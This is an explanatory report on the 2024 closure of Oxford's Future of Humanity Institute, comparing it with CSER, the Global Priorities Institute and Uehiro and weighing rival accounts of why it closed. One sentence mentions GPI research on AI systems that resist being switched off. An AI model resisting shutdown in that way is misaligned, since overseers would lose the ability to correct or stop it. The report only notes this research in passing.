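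Only the third explanation is specific, and it comes from Bostrom, who had no obvious reason to invent something so mundane. He also says he asked whether the email had influenced the decision and that the university said it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted him.

Because the university said so little, reporters relied on FHI's account or its controversies. 404 Media quoted the closing statement at length. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, presented FHI as an influential institute that could not survive academia. The student newspaper Cherwell led with Torres's accusation of eugenics and also mentioned the email, Bankman-Fried's arrest and Elon Musk's donation. The Guardian's headline described Bostrom as "Elon Musk-backed", which Ough thought overstated the importance of one gift.

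Bostrom blamed "a pressure to conform" and a "death by bureaucracy". These phrases spread widely because the faculty offered no competing account. *Future of Humanity Institute shuts* (Adam, 2024), a news article in *Nature*, focused more on what would happen to research on the far future after the closure.

### Where the people and the work went

Bostrom left Oxford when FHI closed, after 16 years as a professor there, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He told Ough that he was "a free man" and had had his fill of academia. He has since founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. He expected to write shorter works from then on, because a book takes years and he thought human-level AI might arrive too soon for that.

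Sandberg kept his home in Oxford but joined the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, an academic institute that does not belong to a university. He works there with the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, which he hoped would become something like FHI for northern Europe. He had come to doubt whether universities were the best place for his kind of work, since they reward publications and citations that may have little to do with a subject's importance. He also wanted several new institutes that did not think alike. He suspected that FHI's staff had shared a picture of the future that outsiders had not challenged enough. Separate institutes could criticise one another, and if one closed, the others could continue.

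Eric Drexler kept working on AI strategy and governance. Long, who had led FHI's programme on digital minds, founded Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems might have interests that people should consider.

Ord stayed at the university, at the Oxford Martin School, and by 2025 was also involved with Forethought, an Oxford non-profit outside the university. Forethought employs Fin Moorhouse, Ord's former research assistant at FHI, and William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism with Ord. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, leaving governments very little time to deal with new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships and the moral status of digital minds. Of the organisations that followed FHI, Forethought works on the most similar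 subjects and has some of the same people, but it does not need a faculty's permission to hire.

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI that helps people flourish. Ough assumes that the university designed the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and much more attention to classical philosophy. The lab's description is similar to FHI's, but the university has not called the lab a replacement, and human flourishing is a much wider subject than extinction risk.

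Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, made the most direct attempt to recreate FHI. Soon after the closure, it asked who might want to join or fund an "FHI of the West" at its conference site in Berkeley, California. The idea appealed to people who thought FHI's culture had mattered more than its connection with Oxford. No institute of that name seems to have opened by late 2026.

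## How institutes in Cambridge and Oxford with similar aims fared

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studied the same dangers as FHI. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford shared FHI's faculty, building and largest funder, and worked on some of the same questions. CSER is still open as of late 2026, but GPI closed in July 2025.

### How the Cambridge centre began

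In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the way to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Price recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that when he asked what Tallinn did these days, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the risk from AI. They then approached Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written *Our Final Century*, and the three founded CSER in November 2012.

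In *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Tallinn recalled three different visions for the centre: to have strong links to the British government, to make existential risk matter more in the world at large, and to be a place for deep academic research. CSER tried to do all three. Tallinn also thought that the field had lacked money, talented people and a good reputation in 2011, and that having "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in the same title had helped its reputation. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the early researchers, had worried when she arrived that other scientists would dismiss the centre as "flakey doom-mongering".

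Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, did much of the work of setting up CSER. According to his curriculum vitae, he had in effect been FHI's deputy director since 2011, while its full-time staff grew from five to 16. He began this work in 2013, became CSER's first executive director in October 2014 and left FHI in April 2015, so he held posts at both for about six months. He has said that he took the Cambridge job somewhat reluctantly and that Bostrom encouraged him to take it.

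By about 2015 CSER had three research grants totalling £2.9 million, as well as its part of the AI project it shared with FHI. The largest grant, for £1.8 million, paid for work on managing extreme risks from new technology. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported this work, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*.

### Shared control and broader research

Nobody at CSER had as much power as Bostrom had at FHI, which he ran throughout its existence. Price was CSER's academic director, Ó hÉigeartaigh managed it, and a management committee under the economist Partha Dasgupta oversaw them. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a board of senior professors who mostly did not work on existential risk and saw the subject quite differently from him.

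CSER also had looser ties to any one department. It appeared on the website of CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, and the university's philosophers presented its work as their own in the 2021 national research assessment. Their submission, the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, names five researchers who joined CSER between 2015 and 2017 and were still there when the university wrote it.

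The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, from early 2020, lists the centre's main areas as biological risks, the environment, AI and the general management of dangerous technology. The centre gave climate change and the loss of nature far more attention than FHI did. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the anniversary panel that it was a mistake to ask how climate change could kill everyone. He wanted to know how it could make the world less safe and leave people more exposed to other hazards. Cremer and Kemp, who was then his colleague, made a similar objection to FHI's approach.

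One of CSER's specialities was structured expert elicitation, a way of collecting experts' judgements when there is too little data to calculate a risk. Typically, the experts give their estimates separately, then see one another's reasons and revise their answers privately. This reduces the influence of whoever is most senior or talks most, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

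CSER's clearest effect on policy was in Parliament. In 2018 Natalie Jones, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and her co-authors proposed an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal group of MPs and peers with no power to make law. CSER's researchers helped set it up and ran its secretariat for the first year, and its coordinator said it would not exist without their research. The researchers also advised Lord Bird, a campaigning peer, on a bill to protect future generations.

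The University of Cambridge wrote its account to win credit for impact, so it probably presents CSER's influence in the most favorable terms. The university says CSER inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk and diplomacy, which FHI also counted among its own achievements. It also attributes OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 to a "CSER recommendation", although the recommendation came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a joint report by CSER, FHI and others.

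### The Leverhulme Centre and CSER's present footing

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh soon helped create a second, better-funded institute in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Price became its academic director while holding the same post at CSER, and CRASSH describes Ó hÉigeartaigh as one of the people who developed it. The centre studies AI in general, including its effects on democracy, the stories people tell about it and how machine intelligence differs from that of animals.

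An outside count gave the Leverhulme Centre the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh, commenting on the count online as Sean_o_h, thought only about a quarter of them worked on questions relevant to governing the most powerful AI. He leads one of the groups studying these questions and works with both centres.

In November 2023 Cambridge put CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the directory entry *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The institute does research and teaches master's and doctoral students. Its *People* page listed 53 people across all three centres in May 2026, of whom 27 were academic staff. If the Leverhulme Centre still has about 25, that leaves about 28 for CSER, the third centre and the common administration. CSER is therefore almost certainly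 smaller than FHI was at its peak.

CSER has changed leaders several times. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until July 2023, when Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on to focus on AI, according to *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*. The Future of Life Institute had given CSER $1 million, which allowed it to offer a director five years of funding. The charity wrote in *University of Cambridge* that CSER could not have recruited Connelly without the money. But Connelly stayed for at most 20 months. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who studies nuclear war and climate change, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

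In May 2026 CSER helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons, and it advertised for new researchers that year. Cambridge has given the centre a stable home, but its researchers still need a steady supply of temporary grants, as FHI's did. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) lists a salary of between £31,236 and £46,049 a year for a post on a programme funded by UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder. The university was also asking the public for donations to CSER.

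### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the better comparison for judging how Oxford treated this kind of research. It opened in 2018 under the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves to study how people could do the most good, and it brought together philosophers, economists and, later, psychologists.

GPI set out to interest ordinary academics in its questions, so it had to publish in journals they read. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and an outside affiliate published in *Econometrica*, one of the most prestigious economics journals. GPI also held 20 academic workshops, and fourteen young economists from its training programme went on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

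GPI's subjects overlapped with FHI's more than its style did. GPI produced *The shutdown problem*, on AI systems that resist being switched off, and Patrick Butlin, who had led FHI's study of consciousness in AI, joined GPI's staff. Some of GPI's best work criticised ideas that FHI had made famous. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), for example, David Thorstad, then at GPI, challenged the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable.

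Suppose humanity faces a one in six chance of extinction this century, as in Toby Ord's estimate, and the same chance in every later century. On average, it will survive another five centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that average to 5.5, and eliminating it raises the average to only 6. Saving humanity now has limited value because something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards. But if the danger is temporary, and the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, halving this century's risk adds more than 800 centuries on average.

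The case that preventing extinction has astronomical value therefore needs a reason to think the risk of extinction will soon fall very low and stay there. Ord expects this, but people who are very pessimistic about the distant future have much less reason to treat preventing extinction as an overwhelming priority. Other philosophers can easily check an argument like this, so GPI's work was more familiar to the faculty than a technical report on brain emulation or AI services.

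Greaves's successor was the economist Eva Vivalt, who took leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI. Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* included more experiments and data, a wider network of economists elsewhere and a possible expansion into AI among its priorities. Open Philanthropy continued to pay for much of this. Sometime after February 2023, it recommended another £2,395,000 for GPI's running costs, partly through the university and partly through Effective Ventures, the charity that also handled some of FHI's money.

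Vivalt resigned for personal reasons about two years after arriving, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director. In an online discussion at the time, Vivalt agreed that money had become harder to get, but said GPI had other funders and that people were exaggerating its dependence on one. GPI had dropped its yearly fellowship for doctoral students mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time. Vivalt also expected most of GPI's influence to come through academics at other universities, and saw the growth of their work as a sign that the field had matured.

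The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. On its last web page, GPI described its achievements and said that others would continue parts of its research, but did not explain why it was closing. Neither the faculty nor Open Philanthropy appears to have given a reason. Tighter funding, the lack of a permanent director and the shift towards outside researchers could each have contributed. GPI's close partner the Forethought Foundation, a charity that William MacAskill had founded in 2018 to work on the same questions, had already shut down in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. It is a different organisation from Forethought, the newer Oxford non-profit that works on AI.

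When FHI closed in April 2024, people discussing it online pointed to GPI as the closest surviving equivalent at Oxford, and some concluded that a more conventional institute could last there. GPI closed 15 months after FHI. It had been able to keep recruiting during FHI's hiring freeze, but it is no longer an example of how FHI might have survived.

### What became of the Uehiro Centre

The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's first neighbour, fared much better. On 1 October 2024, less than six months after FHI closed, Oxford replaced the centre with a larger Uehiro Oxford Institute. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese charity that had supported the centre since 2003, funded the new institute. The university says the gift also covers senior posts and graduate scholarships.

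The new Uehiro institute left the Faculty of Philosophy and now belongs directly to the Humanities Division. According to Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024), the university moved it because ethical problems need several disciplines to work together. FHI's senior staff could have made the same argument for their own institute, which had far fewer philosophers. Oxford could evidently move a research centre out of the faculty when it wanted to. However, Uehiro had a generous patron who had supported it for 20 years and no public quarrel with the faculty, and it kept strong links with the philosophers after it left.

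The Uehiro Oxford Institute still occupies much of two floors of Littlegate House, FHI's old home. Its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) lists five new postdoctoral researchers, 46 visitors and a successful master's course in practical ethics. The institute's projects are often practical, such as a free online tool that takes museum trustees through the moral questions of returning a cultural object. The institute also counts the 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture among its highlights. GPI used to run this lecture series to encourage philosophers to study global priorities.

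Roger Crisp, a professor of moral philosophy, led Uehiro through the change. Thomas Douglas became interim director on 1 October 2026 and will serve while the Humanities Division looks for a permanent director, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*.

### Which differences could explain CSER's survival

| | FHI | CSER | GPI | Uehiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
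| Host | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | The same faculty until 2024, then Oxford's Humanities Division |
| Governance | One director, under the faculty | A management committee of senior academics, at least until 2021 | A director, under the faculty | A director, now under the Division |
| Director's standing | Founder and professor, in charge for 19 years | Since 2023, senior academics recruited from outside | An Oxford philosopher, then an economist on leave from Toronto | Oxford professors |
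| Main funder | Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Templeton for the largest early project, then a mixture | Open Philanthropy, among others | Uehiro Foundation |
| Largest known staff | About 40 | Unclear | 12, in 2020 | 21, in 2020 |
| Main output | Books, reports and papers across many fields | Papers, expert studies and policy advice | Journal papers in philosophy and economics | Practical ethics, teaching and public engagement |
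| End | April 2024 | Still open | July 2025 | Still open |

With two institutes open and two closed, a difference that seems to explain everything is very easy to find. If a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the director had children, is as likely to be true as false of each institute, it has a one in eight chance of perfectly separating the open institutes from the closed ones. Among ten such unrelated facts, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one will do so. A difference is worth taking seriously only if it could plausibly have kept an institute open and was present at the right time.

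Shared leadership passes both tests better than anything else in the table. Price, Rees and Dasgupta were all eminent Cambridge professors, so several people could defend CSER to the university from its first years. FHI's staff had nobody to speak for them when Oxford suspended Bostrom. CSER has also changed directors twice since 2023 without closing, but GPI closed even though it too had replaced its founding director.

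CSER and Uehiro, the two surviving institutes, both sit outside a philosophy faculty, in bodies that teach degree courses, but these arrangements are too recent to explain how they survived their earlier years. CSER had already lasted 11 years when Cambridge created its present home. Uehiro spent 21 years in the same faculty as FHI, so leaving it cannot be why Uehiro survived until 2024. The move may help Uehiro from now on, because teaching brings in fees and gives a university obligations to students that it cannot drop at short notice.

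Having several funders probably helped CSER, but FHI had more money than it could spend. Uehiro is growing even though it relies heavily on one foundation. Money might matter more in GPI's case, but nobody has published enough about its finances to tell.

Even these few cases cast doubt on some explanations for the closures. CSER remains open with existential risk in its name, so the subject alone cannot be enough to make a university close an institute. Oxford enlarged Uehiro, which it would probably not have done if it were hostile to every centre of this kind. GPI closed even though it had published in respected journals throughout.

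Both institutes that closed had close ties to effective altruism. *barkbellowroar's quick takes* describes GPI's closure as the end of the movement's presence inside the university after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's business. The faculty had frozen FHI's hiring two years before that collapse, so the collapse cannot have started FHI's troubles. It may have made Oxford less willing to rescue either institute, but no one from the university has said so.

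### What shared control cost

Ó hÉigeartaigh has described the drawbacks of Cambridge's arrangement. When he took over at CSER, he was nowhere near a professorship, and a board of senior people was already in place. The founder whose views were closest to his own chose not to help run the centre. By 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh could see how much this would limit him, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. Ó hÉigeartaigh defends both Cambridge centres but says they turned out quite different from what he would have built alone. In hindsight, he thinks that if he had wanted to carry out his own ideas, he should have become a professor first and then started something smaller.

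Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, was much harsher. After FHI closed, he argued that Bostrom had protected its independence while CSER and the Leverhulme Centre had gone down a worse path. He thought other institutes in FHI's position had given in to outside pressure and ended up with empty ideas. He gave no examples in that discussion, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed readers to what he believed was an earlier critique by Habryka of a strategy article by the leaders of the two Cambridge centres. Later in the exchange, Habryka became more sympathetic to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people were telling FHI's story too one-sidedly.

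The criticism is partly fair. Nothing from CSER has spread as widely as existential risk, information hazards or the arguments in *Superintelligence*, and its best-known report on AI was a joint project with FHI. But CSER started seven years later and never had Bostrom. Its other aims included bringing climate scientists and biologists into the field and giving politicians proposals they could use, and a count of famous ideas is a poor measure of that work.

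Adrian Currie, a philosopher at CSER, argued in 2018 that the study of existential risk needs an unusual kind of creativity, and that the rewards in most traditional sciences do little to encourage it. Grants can have the same effect. The programme for which CSER was hiring in April 2026 is meant to help civil servants find and use academic research. This work is useful but has no special connection with human extinction.

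## Competing explanations of the closure

People who knew FHI well still disagree about why it closed, partly because they are explaining different events. The faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, nobody managed to rescue the institute over the next three years, and in late 2023 the faculty decided to let the remaining contracts run out. A scandal in 2023, for example, might explain the decision about the contracts but not the freeze.

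### Bureaucracy and pressure to conform

Bostrom and Sandberg blame the faculty. Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". On this account, FHI needed to move fast and hire unusual people, but it depended on an organisation used to filling permanent teaching posts slowly, and the rules multiplied until FHI could hardly function. Bostrom adds that FHI came under pressure to conform. In a statement in the Oxford Times, he pointed out that FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty although most of its researchers were no longer philosophers. He told Ough that the situation was "intolerable", but spoke gently of the faculty's staff.

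Oxford's administration could have been slow without any ill will, but pressure to conform would mean that somebody wanted FHI to change. The evidence that the administration was slow is good, and includes the 308 emails about one small grant and the money for pandemic forecasting that Oxford could not accept in time. Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting, told Ough that universities process grants on a different timescale from a crisis, and that he came to fear the same problem with other risks FHI studied. The evidence of pressure is weaker. Selection panels favoured conventional careers, but the faculty also praised FHI's programme for young researchers and hoped the institute would work more closely with scientists. One former staff member wondered whether other academics had envied FHI, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

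Bureaucracy is a weak explanation for the closure, because FHI grew from four people to about 40 under the same faculty in its first 15 years. Slow administration also doesn't explain why somebody decided to stop FHI from hiring while the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same faculty, kept recruiting. Ough does not report which of the new rules of 2019 and 2020 Bostrom meant.

Ough noted in his 2025 book that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. GPI closed in July of that year, but nobody has publicly blamed bureaucracy, so its closure adds little support to Bostrom's case.

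### The monthly meetings

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became FHI's administrator in 2011, thinks Bostrom's handling of the faculty was probably the main cause of the closure. In an online discussion after FHI closed, someone asked whether Oxford had acted out of jealousy, fear for its reputation or "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the incompetence was largely Bostrom's, in managing the relationship. He later said he would have chosen different words in another setting, but stood by the judgement.

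Ó hÉigeartaigh's main evidence is a story from his first months in the job. FHI's staff regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and began meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring, or tell someone who needed to know, and its failure to do so had been giving the administrator a lot of extra work. After the meetings began, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. One Easter Monday he gave up his holiday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

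Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that people at FHI had confused intellectual independence with defying the administration. He thought independence was worth fighting for, but that most of the university's procedures did not threaten it. FHI could have followed them with little effort and saved its goodwill for the disputes that mattered. He says Bostrom was stubborn about a huge range of small things, from fonts to expensive cups, and FHI treated many of them as battles to win against the university, which took up a lot of time on both sides.

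Sandberg concedes much of this. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that FHI neglected university politics, sent badly judged messages and failed to reorganise well as it grew. Elsewhere in the report, he lists organisational politics among the things FHI gave little weight to, and advises founders of similar institutes to shield eccentric researchers from bureaucracy without ignoring politics.

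The monthly meetings are the closest thing to an experiment. The host and the director stayed the same, one habit changed, and most of the trouble went away. But this is a single case from when FHI was small, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes it, also takes credit for the improvement. He left in 2015, five years before the freeze, although he was still working with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022. He accepts that by FHI's later years the bad feeling may have been too entrenched for this approach to work. He compares the relationship to a failing marriage, in which each side puts the worst interpretation on whatever the other does, and says that Oxford also behaved very badly at times.

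Later administrators worked very hard on the same problem and failed, which counts against his explanation. They may have failed because the goodwill had already gone, or because the faculty had come to object to something that better manners could not fix.

### Habryka's challenge and Flynn's disagreement

Oliver Habryka challenged Ó hÉigeartaigh in the same discussion. He argued that Bostrom's refusal to compromise had been crucial to FHI's success, and that anyone in such a conflict would make some visible mistakes. He said he had repeatedly seen the university bully FHI in ways that looked crazy to him. He thought FHI should have fought harder, for instance by threatening to leave or by refusing certain limits even if that meant closing sooner, because this would at least have avoided years of slow decline. Habryka said that he had little first-hand knowledge and held this view with low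 confidence. He also criticised Ó hÉigeartaigh's own record at Cambridge. Some participants thought this criticism was unfair, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found it upsetting.

Habryka then talked privately with other people from FHI and partly changed his mind. He still thought some of the university's actions seemed unreasonable, but he had become more sympathetic to the view that people were rewriting history to turn Oxford into a bogeyman, and that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality had hurt both sides. His change of mind is some evidence for this view, because he had started out firmly on Bostrom's side and the people he consulted knew the institute from the inside. He did not say who they were or what they had told him.

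Carrick Flynn, who had also dealt with the faculty during three and a half years at FHI, wrote that he divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but didn't say exactly how. He still told readers to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's account seriously, even where it differed from his own, and credited Ó hÉigeartaigh's careful diplomacy with helping to keep FHI alive. In another comment, the administrator who sent the 308 emails, almost certainly Flynn, wrote more bluntly that Oxford had killed FHI.

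Flynn compared the administrators' position to being between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder. Flynn blames Oxford more than Ó hÉigeartaigh does, but the smaller grinder seems likely to have been FHI's own leadership. If so, Flynn remembers the administrators being under pressure from both sides.

### Different purposes and rapid growth

Niel Bowerman's explanation does not require either side to have acted badly. If the faculty valued journal papers and FHI valued useful ideas, each could do its job well and still disappoint the other. The difference became harder to ignore as FHI grew. A comparison that circulated after the closure likened FHI to a colourful fish that had outgrown its hole and could either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

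FHI's growth fits the timing of the freeze better than any other explanation. The two sides had wanted different things since 2005, but the freeze came only in 2020, after FHI had received its record grant in 2018 and soon afterwards reached its largest size. GPI was free to hire, which also supports Bowerman's explanation, since GPI was much smaller and published in journals that philosophers respected.

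But by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, and its largest team had left. If size had been the whole problem, the faculty could have lifted the freeze then, perhaps with a limit on numbers. Oxford could also have moved FHI out of the faculty, as it later did with the Uehiro Centre. Bowerman had left three years before the freeze, so he can describe the mismatch but not how the faculty decided to respond.

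### Bostrom's leadership

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in his resignation letter, and Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar, criticised how Bostrom ran FHI. Their criticism overlaps with Ó hÉigeartaigh's but suggests a different remedy. A skilled administrator might have been enough if the trouble lay in relations with the faculty, but if Bostrom would not delegate or listen, FHI needed a new director or someone with real authority alongside him.

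Cremer told Ough that stubbornness may be a good quality in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that has to survive in a deeply political setting. She compared the situation to a brain overriding the body's signals of stress. In summarising her view, Ough calls Bostrom's leadership autocratic.

Cotton-Barratt is the more convincing witness because he admired Bostrom and wanted FHI to improve. Cremer had broader objections to the institute, since she also thinks a good part of its research was poor and perhaps even harmful. Open Philanthropy had raised a similar complaint about management in 2017, so the criticism was not just hindsight.

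However, Bostrom led FHI in much the same way during its rise. When Oxford suspended him in 2023, it could have discussed a new director with the other senior staff. By their account, it refused to talk to them at all, and then let him return. Oxford may have felt it could not fairly replace someone still under investigation, but a university that thought a new director would solve the problem would probably have acted differently. A new director would not have guaranteed FHI's survival either, since GPI replaced its founder and still closed.

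### Scandal and reputation

The best argument that FHI's reputation contributed to its closure is that by 2023 the institute had become an embarrassment, so nobody at Oxford had much reason to save it.

The scandals cannot have started the decline, because the freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed and more than two years before the email surfaced. Hostility to effective altruism could be older than either scandal. Ough suggests that the movement's uncompromising utilitarianism annoys people. But GPI, which was also close to the movement, kept hiring during FHI's freeze.

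The scandals may still have prevented FHI from being saved. It needed a college or another department to take it in, and few would have wanted an institute whose director the university had suspended. The decision to let the contracts lapse also came within months of Bostrom's return to work in August 2023. Bostrom says the university assured him that the email played no part, but this is weak evidence, because the university had just cleared him and was very unlikely to tell him otherwise.

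Oxford does not seem to have rejected FHI's people or subject permanently, since two years after the closure several of the institute's leading figures were again working together in an Oxford programme. The programme, Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, is apparently based in the physics department and held small discussions throughout 2026 about where AI is heading. The physicist Shivaji Sondhi directs it, Sandberg leads its research, and Ord is an affiliate. Bostrom spoke there in May 2026 about life and purpose after superintelligence. The physicists might still have refused to take in the whole of FHI in 2023, because a discussion series creates far fewer contracts than an institute.

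### The lack of capacity

Bostrom says the university cited a lack of capacity to manage FHI. This is plausible, because short contracts create a great deal of work. An institute with 40 people on two-year contracts, 30 per cent of which were extended, would need 14 new appointments a year. The faculty had 55 professors and associate professors. If each stayed for 25 years, it would fill about two of those posts a year. On these figures, FHI would need about six times as many new appointments, with fewer people. The real difference was smaller because the faculty also had temporary staff, but FHI clearly made more work than its headcount suggests.

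Lack of capacity is therefore a plausible reason for the freeze, but a poor one for the closure. By late 2023 FHI was much smaller, and the hiring freeze meant it made very few new appointments. Open Philanthropy was also willing to pay for administration, which should have eased any shortage. Within four months of the closure, the faculty had the capacity for a new AI lab.

### More than one sufficient cause

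Toby Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", but Ough does not report which causes he had in mind. An event is overdetermined when it has more than one cause and each would have been enough to bring it about alone. If Ord was right, fixing only one of FHI's problems would not have saved it.

A weaker version of his claim leads to a similar conclusion. If FHI had three independent problems, each with an even chance of closing it, its chance of surviving all three would be one in eight. Solving one would raise that to one in four, so FHI would still probably have closed.

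Several of the suspected causes eased after 2020. FHI shrank, Bostrom was away for months, and the university then cleared him, yet the freeze continued. This would fit Ord's explanation, but it would also fit one main cause that never went away, a loss of trust between the faculty and FHI. FHI's disregard for procedures, its rapid growth, the approach to the vice-chancellor and Cotton-Barratt's leaked letter could all have damaged that trust. They would then be steps in one process, which someone might have stopped early with little effort, as Ó hÉigeartaigh believes he did in 2011.

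### The witnesses and the missing records

Nearly all the testimony comes from people who worked at FHI. Ough spoke to Bostrom, Sandberg, Bowerman, Cotton-Barratt, Kulveit, Cremer and several others. Chris Timpson, the faculty's former chair, declined to comment, and the university only repeated its public statement. An unnamed academic with links to the faculty told Ough, half in jest, that paperwork had killed a research "SAS team", a reference to Britain's special forces.

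The former staff whom Ough interviewed agreed that the freeze was meant to stifle FHI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had worked together and heard the same stories, and none of them is known to have been present when the faculty made its decision.

The magazine that published the shorter version of Ough's account disclosed in the article that it receives money from Open Philanthropy. The article includes Cotton-Barratt's criticism of Bostrom and the university's complaints about FHI, so there is little sign that the magazine was protecting the institute. Cremer's harsher comments appear only in the book, though the magazine may have cut them for length. Bostrom hosts the book chapter, including her comments, on his website. Ough was hardly a detached observer, since he had visited FHI in the mid-2010s and describes himself at the time as a "breathless" young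 reporter.

Sandberg wrote his history while the Philosophy Faculty still employed him. Oxford's repository lists the faculty as his department and dates the report's deposit to 12 April 2024, four days before the closure. He used comments from other people at FHI, but his account of the faculty's conduct is still one side's version. His admissions about FHI are more reliable because they count against his own side, and the same is true of Ó hÉigeartaigh's admission that Oxford sometimes behaved badly.

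Written records could settle much of this. Oxford is a public body, so it has to consider freedom of information requests for them, although it can withhold some material, including personal information.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Faculty Board minutes from 2020 | Who imposed the freeze, for what reasons, and whether FHI could have done anything to end it |
| Correspondence between Open Philanthropy and the vice-chancellor | What the foundation asked for, and whether the request made matters worse |
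| Findings of the 2022 review | What the reviewers thought of FHI's research, size and management |
| Records of the talks with the physics department | Who ended them, and why |
| Papers behind the decision of late 2023 | Whether capacity, cost or reputation mattered most by then |

The minutes from 2020 would be the most useful because they predate the scandals. Complaints from the Board about missed procedures and overworked administrators would support Ó hÉigeartaigh and the university, while objections to the kind of research FHI did would support Bostrom. But committees often record their decisions without the reasons, so accounts from the faculty's administrators would also be needed. The one who met Ó hÉigeartaigh every month could confirm or dispute his account.
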